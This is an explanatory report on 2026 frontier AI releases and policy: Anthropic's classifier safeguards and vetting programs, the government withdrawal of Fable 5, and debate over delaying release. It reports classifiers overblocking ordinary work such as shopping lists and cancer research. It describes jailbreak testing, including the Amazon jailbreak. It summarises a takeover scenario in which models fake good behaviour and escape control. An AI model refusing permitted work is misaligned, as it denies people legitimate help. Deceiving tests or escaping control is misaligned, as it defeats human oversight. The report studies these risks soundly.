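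That calculation assumes that the weaker model is nearly as useful, which is true for most everyday questions but not for a security engineer or biologist with a problem that only the strongest model can solve. For that person, a fallback may be little better than a refusal, so the lab needs a way to let such people past the classifier. This also helps everyone else, because it reduces false alarms without loosening the public safeguards. If security professionals and biologists account for 30,000 of the false alarms and the lab can vet the users behind half of those, 15,000 false alarms disappear.

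Anthropic reported from early data that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But if malicious sessions are very rare, nearly all the flagged sessions came from people who meant no harm.

Safeguards that flag an average of 5% of sessions can also affect users very unevenly. If 4% of all sessions involved security or biology and the classifiers flagged every one of them, they would need to flag only about 1% of other sessions to average 5%. Some professionals in those fields would then be flagged every time, even though most users would hardly notice the safeguards.

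### Who the classifiers blocked

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The same article listed bug reports to Anthropic, including one about a refusal to help edit an application security architect's résumé. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* reported that sheep RNA sequencing data and shopping lists were also blocked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "overeager" but noted that nobody had to use Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before.

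These anecdotes can't show how common such blocks were, and they mix two problems. Blocking a shopping list is a classifier error, but blocking a cancer researcher in June was roughly what Anthropic intended, because the company had chosen to block almost all of biology.

The distinction matters when Anthropic reports progress. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A virologist's harmless vaccine work may therefore not count as a false positive. Anthropic could eliminate every false positive in this sense and still give the virologist the weaker model.

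Many scientists were in this position over the summer. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but said that those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus-class models.

### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Before launch, Anthropic tested whether people could get past the classifiers. It ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, and participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside testing organisations found none on long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial period. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

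That last test used single messages, but a determined attacker can keep a conversation going. Anthropic therefore also built an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get past the safeguards and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public Claude models had. The tasks in the test were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

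A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence that one is hard to find, but not that none exists. If testers found them at a steady average rate of three per 1,000 hours, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in the first 1,000, so the result can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, attackers who spent 10,000 hours on the public model would find about 30. The real rate may be far lower, and attackers differ from paid testers in skill and patience, but a widely used model will face many more hours of attack than any test before its release.

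Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough for staff to detect an attack before anyone uses it widely. According to its help page, Anthropic bills users for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This makes attacks more costly, but it also charges honest users whom the classifier blocks by mistake.

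A model with no known universal jailbreak can still have smaller weaknesses. Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The discovery led to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic classed the method as a minor jailbreak, one that got into the safety margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it. In Anthropic's own tests, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

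Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others who have the Amazon report can check. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

The dispute showed that the industry had no agreed standard for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique.

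Anthropic's later claims depend partly on such judgements. After internal and external testing, it reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This could be a weaker claim than reporting no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that took great skill to discover and use would score lower on the last two criteria.

### How Anthropic vets defenders

Security professionals can get past some of the classifiers through the Cyber Verification Program. It originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. In October 2026, Anthropic extended it to Mythos and split it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

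| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but slower because of high demand |
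| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant, such as the volunteer maintainer of an open-source project, shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will not allow long-lived keys.

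The higher tiers require more. For Red Team Access, an organisation must run background checks on staff, use devices it controls and limit outgoing network traffic. It must also prove its experience, which a testing firm can do with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without either needs, among other things, at least two testers with professional certificates and a redacted test report or client reference from the past year. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

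These checks mostly establish who someone is and how well they protect their account. Anthropic can't use them to predict what that person will do later, so it also monitors approved users and, by default, requires them to let it retain their data. Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and it can withdraw access at any time.

The security rules address a risk Anthropic had already faced with Mythos Preview, which outsiders used without permission. A stolen key that expires within a week is much less useful to a thief, though a week is still enough time to find a flaw.

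Some well-intentioned defenders won't qualify for access. Anthropic considers whether an applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security company needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Individuals, however skilled, can't apply for the tier that allows exploit development.

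Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by late August, and by November organisations doing biomedical research could apply. Approved users get Mythos with safeguards that allow professional research and development in the life sciences, while all the other safeguards, including those against building cyberattacks, stay in place.

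### Offering the results without the model

Anthropic also lets companies benefit from Mythos without vetting their staff for direct access. Since 21 August, customers on its Enterprise plan have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. A user picks a code repository, and the model scans it in the background. The user then gets a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch.

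Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that models are most dangerous when users can talk to them directly, because a malicious user can keep steering them towards harm. A customer of Claude Security cannot ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

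This goes further than Shevlane's structured access, because customers can use only one of the model's functions. A list of flaws is still useful to attackers, though. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository. An attacker who did this would at least need an Enterprise account and would have to build the exploit without Mythos.

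### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has narrowed the public safeguards since June, starting with biology. In August it rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It later described the 85% as a fall in flags on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, which is a narrower claim. The improvement mostly helped patients, students and doctors, because requests about professional research still went to the weaker model.

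Anthropic then relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1. It began to let the public model find software flaws, though not build exploits for them, and told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. That figure is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, which Anthropic had tightened in June, so part of the reduction may only have reversed that change. But Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, even though Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is more capable. Its safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

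One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. They are the same model, so the difference probably comes mainly from tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keep the same design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists lower prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows how the treatment of requests to the public model has changed.

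| Type of request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Everyday biology and medicine | Opus 4.8 usually answers | Fable usually answers |
| Professional biology, such as drug design | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 usually answers |
| Some work on developing frontier AI | Hidden limits | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |
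| Trying to extract the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 answers if a classifier detects distillation | Nobody answers |

Fallback is not useful for the case in the last row. A weaker answer still gives a biologist some help, but Anthropic does not want to give any help to someone trying to copy its model.

### Google's different choice

Like Mythos, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives vetted users the same model the public has, but with fewer safeguards. Google, by contrast, announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September without yet releasing it to the public. It gave the model first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, and voluntarily gave the US government early access.

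Google said it restricted access to Argon because hackers might misuse the model. According to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google said that Argon had a leading ability to find and fix critical software flaws. Early testers had used it to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world rely on. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information, and other advanced models had missed it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The company wanted feedback from testers before it made the model widely available.

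Google had designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and was monitoring its reasoning for signs that it was going beyond what users wanted. Google still withheld the whole model, including the coding, legal and financial skills it was advertising. This decision resembles Anthropic's April decision more than its June one.

Each approach has an advantage. Google could fix weaknesses in its safeguards before releasing the model to the public, whereas Anthropic learned of Amazon's discovery after releasing Fable 5 to the public. But Anthropic could learn how its classifiers treated a far wider range of people, including immunologists and someone writing a shopping list. Google's first testers were security experts, who would probably discover less about false alarms in other fields.

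Google offers vetted access through its Fairwind Program to organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. An approved organisation can give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. It must track what they do and can't share or resell access. Members may analyse malware, take software apart to see how it works, and simulate attacks with permission. Anthropic's rules are similar, but Anthropic also admits individuals.

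Google planned to widen access to Argon in steps, beginning with paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had given no date for general availability. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, covers the Fairwind Program, independent outside testing, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

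## Who decides when a model may be released?

At the start of 2026, American labs decided for themselves when to release their models. By July, the US government had caused one lab to withdraw a model from all its customers and had persuaded another to release a model only to organisations officials had vetted. Congress had passed no law giving officials a general power over AI releases. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier models, but these mainly require labs to assess risks and produce documents.

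The federal approach began to change after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China.

### The June executive order

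On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

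A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", so they end when restricted access begins, not when the public gets the model. If a lab used all 30 days and then gave its partners four weeks of early access, the public would wait about two months. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access can last.

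An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Both the draft and the final order rejected that model. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

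The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, which companies may choose to join, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. This could help with the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed. But the only grants mentioned in the order are for developing ways to detect flaws, not for fixing them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after the order. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

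The directive was an export control, a legal tool for keeping sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

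Mythos 5 came back first, when the government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* put at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after withdrawing it.

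Commerce officials ended the licence requirement once Anthropic had made several promises about security, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic published four commitments that day:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
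- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs towards a voluntary industry standard for security and testing.

Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it said the list combined that work with new proposals. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much the government gained from the standoff.

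### Did the jailbreak justify a recall?

The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. This turned out to be the method Amazon's researchers had found.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Behind its classifiers, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. When officials hear that such a model's safeguards have failed, they can't immediately know how badly. Suspending access is reversible if the alarm proves false, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

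Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, and that if one were enough to recall a model available to hundreds of millions of people, labs could hardly release anything new.

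On the technical question, Anthropic had the better argument. Its later tests of weaker models supported its account. It also reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic, but if Anthropic reported it accurately, the government's own experts did not think the original safeguards were weak.

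The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Canada lost access. A way around Fable 5's classifiers was also no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do the work those classifiers blocked.

Still, Anthropic's argument relied on facts that took time to establish. On 12 June it had only verbal evidence from the government and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It did not publish its full comparison with other models until 30 June. A pause of a few days to check the jailbreak would have been defensible, but a pause of nearly three weeks, imposed without written reasons, is harder to defend.

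Anthropic did not object to government intervention in principle. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

### GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone. Instead, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, it began a preview for around 20 organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this on social media as "bad news". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that in this process it shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

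OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it accepted the request because it thought a short preview was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while the administration worked out the framework that the June order called for. But OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

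OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. Sol had not reached the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as one reason for "a phased release". This explanation is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement that the company had planned to open access immediately.

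During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Outside specialists kept looking for jailbreaks, and OpenAI asked customers whether the safeguards interrupted normal work. Sol became generally available on 9 July, after 13 days.

### How voluntary is the system?

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

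Policy experts with different politics disagreed with the White House. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological development, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day Sol's preview began. It argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary preapproval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued similarly in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab.

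The critics are probably right about the pressure, because a lab that declines a request now knows that the government can take a model offline in one evening. This also makes it hard to tell whether later cooperation is voluntary. Google said it voluntarily gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but a company would probably say that whether or not it felt free to refuse.

Unlike a normal licensing system, the current one gives labs and the public no published criteria, deadlines or way to appeal, so "licensing" is not quite the right word for it. A formal system might restrain the government more. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop the administration from requiring permits without authority from Congress. But courts can act only if someone sues, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate instead.

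The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the unanswered questions. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

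During the 30-day review, the framework also limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Axios did not specify whether the employees work for the lab or the government. If they work for the lab, the framework limits internal deployment as well as release, at least during the review.

Officials showed the participating companies the final version of the Trump AI framework at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Even those companies may therefore not remember all the details. The final version had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face.

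Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagined the government naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leaving out the other's, or delaying one company's model while letting a rival release its own. Anthropic had a particular reason to worry, because it had been in a legal fight since February with the Defense Department, which wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". The center accepted that the June export controls might have been legitimate, but it wanted Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

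### What existing laws require

None of the three main laws on frontier models makes a lab wait for official approval before release.

| Law | What a lab must do | Can the authorities stop a release? | Does it cover internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it launches | No, but the state can seek a fine if a lab breaks its own framework | Yes, through risk assessments and reports to the state |
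| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and reports | No, but the state can seek fines | Yes, the framework must address it |
| EU AI Act, with duties for these models since August 2025 | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and keep documentation | Not through advance approval, but the European Commission can require a lab to restrict or withdraw a model | Mostly no, until the model is on the EU market |

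SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law lets each developer write its own safety framework but requires the developer to follow it. If a lab promises in its framework to delay a model that crosses a threshold, breaking that promise is illegal. The lab can change the framework, though, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

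SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Before a large developer uses a new model extensively inside the company, it must review its risk assessments and check whether its protections are adequate. It must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state cannot order the developer to stop using the model.

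New York nearly banned labs from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its legislature passed the ban in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the law close to California's. New York will still be stricter in some ways, such as requiring labs to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

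The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its toughest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be well before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including by requiring a lab to withdraw a model. But the law largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a lab could use a model internally for months while few of the duties applied.

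The penalties differ greatly too. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company covered by the full rules. The EU can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab that expected a release to earn billions might treat California's fine as a minor cost, though it would also have to consider the damage to its reputation.

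Rules that delay a release without limiting internal deployment can also widen the gap between a lab's internal models and those available to the public, because the lab can keep using and improving a model before releasing it.

### Proposals in Congress

Two days after Trump signed the June order, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to publish safety plans, much as SB 53 does, but would stop states from making laws about how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders but thought the draft deserved the attention it got.

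In July, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl, reported that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted labs to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. The month before, Anthropic had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

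That authority might be narrow, judging by a confidential Anthropic bill that was leaked in October. Politico published the bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The government would have to prove the risk in court, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

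Independent evaluators would periodically examine labs and their models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a later bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. In the Fable 5 episode, for example, the government acted in June without going to court, and a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would have fallen far short of the draft's test. The test would have spared Anthropic's customers an unnecessary withdrawal, but it would also apply in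 a more serious case.

The word "imminent" is a problem for unreleased models. In August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The warning was a good reason to slow down, but not evidence that an attack was about to happen. A court might not see an imminent risk until after release, when blocking the model would do less good.

Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill, including wording on state laws that it called "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put Anthropic's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company ultimately wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people assume a circulating bill is what its author wants, so a weak one can become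 the starting point for negotiations.

None of these proposals had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

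## What does it cost to keep a finished model from the public?

A lab that withholds a finished model usually keeps using it, often to help build the next one. Critics of delay argue that the public loses the model's benefits while its most dangerous use continues inside the lab. Delay also leaves some defenders and researchers without the best tools, and it can give the lab and its chosen partners an advantage over everyone else. It does give society time to prepare, but only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

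### The case against delay

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published the fullest version of this argument in *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post appeared in mid-2026, while the government was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol. Its main concern is an AI takeover, in which a model seizes power either for goals of its own or on behalf of a few people. It describes the path to a takeover as two repeating steps:

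1. A lab uses a model internally to develop a more capable one.
2. The lab releases the more capable model. If that model has both the goal of taking over and the ability to do it, it does. Otherwise the lab uses it internally, and the process returns to step one.

The post argues that a safety test just before release comes too late, even though the disaster happens at the second step, because the model used in the first step determines the goals of its successor. In *AI 2027*, a model fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, one whose goals conflict with what people intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have stopped it.

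The post also argues that a lab probably could not keep such a model locked up until it was safe. The model might fake good behavior in tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competition would push the lab to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or somebody might steal its weights.

Keeping a finished model from the public would also give people and governments less chance to understand the technology and react to it. Fewer people would have frontier capabilities, so power would become more concentrated. Outside safety researchers would have weaker models to study and to use in their work. The post includes a guess that a limited release such as Project Glasswing misses most of these benefits.

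The paper concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term. Over roughly one to five years, it finds the effect unclear, because a public release also teaches society about the risks and lets more defenders use the model. Beyond that, it argues that delay probably does harm. It also concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models permanently behind those available to defenders. But this would take discipline and cost a great deal, and society would be unprepared if public models later improved suddenly.

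The post also says that speeding up rivals is plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because other developers can use a public model in their own research or train on its answers. Its guess is that the benefits still outweigh this drawback, and it adds that a lab can limit how much a public model helps with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has tried to do.

The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would be a good reason to wait a few months, even though it would fall well short of a global catastrophe. Anthropic also had no safeguards in February that could reliably stop the public from building exploits with the model.

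The post's general recommendation is that labs and governments shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. This recommendation does not depend on the Mythos example. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the post also recommends that labs release them to the public before using them for that research.

### How far ahead are the labs' own models?

The argument matters more if the delay between internal use and public release is long. Labs rarely publish the date when staff first used a model, so outsiders can work out only a minimum delay for most models.

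| Model | Earliest known use or test in 2026 | First public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use on 24 February | Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on 9 June | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview for approved customers on 26 June | 9 July | At least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests by 6 August | From 3 September | At least 4 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Outside testing by 23 September | As Fable 5.2 on 9 November | Nearly 7 weeks or more |

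The last row relies on METR (2026), which recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

In the forum post *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton used a METR chart to estimate the gap in capability between Anthropic's internal and public models. The chart uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, and dates internal models by when most employees could use them. By his estimate, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one from late February to late September, or 5.4 points counting the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

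A delay of the same length also creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a 15-week delay covers as much progress as about 28 weeks did previously. For the assessment, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

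METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Still, the central estimate supports a key premise of the AI Futures argument, that labs already use their models to build better ones. Labs can still do this with a model they keep from the public.

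The assessment also shows why outsiders might misjudge the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but the extra data points make it harder to explain the acceleration as a single jump.

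In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Could delaying release slow development too?

The AI Futures post raises an important objection to its own argument. Even if delaying release does more harm than good by itself, it might be a first step towards delaying internal use or development, because people may more readily accept a limit on training once they have accepted one on release. The post calls this very possible, but expresses hope that anyone who supports delay for this reason will admit it, at least to themselves.

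The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI held back Astra's release and also paused parts of its training, but the training pauses began with the July break-in at Hugging Face, not with a decision about release. Anthropic withheld Mythos but kept using it internally. According to Axios, Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that language in February. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that humans would need more than one company's temporary pause to stay in charge of their own civilization.

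Some labs might stop releasing their best models altogether. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Options under debate included reserving future frontier models for internal use and stopping the training of new ones.

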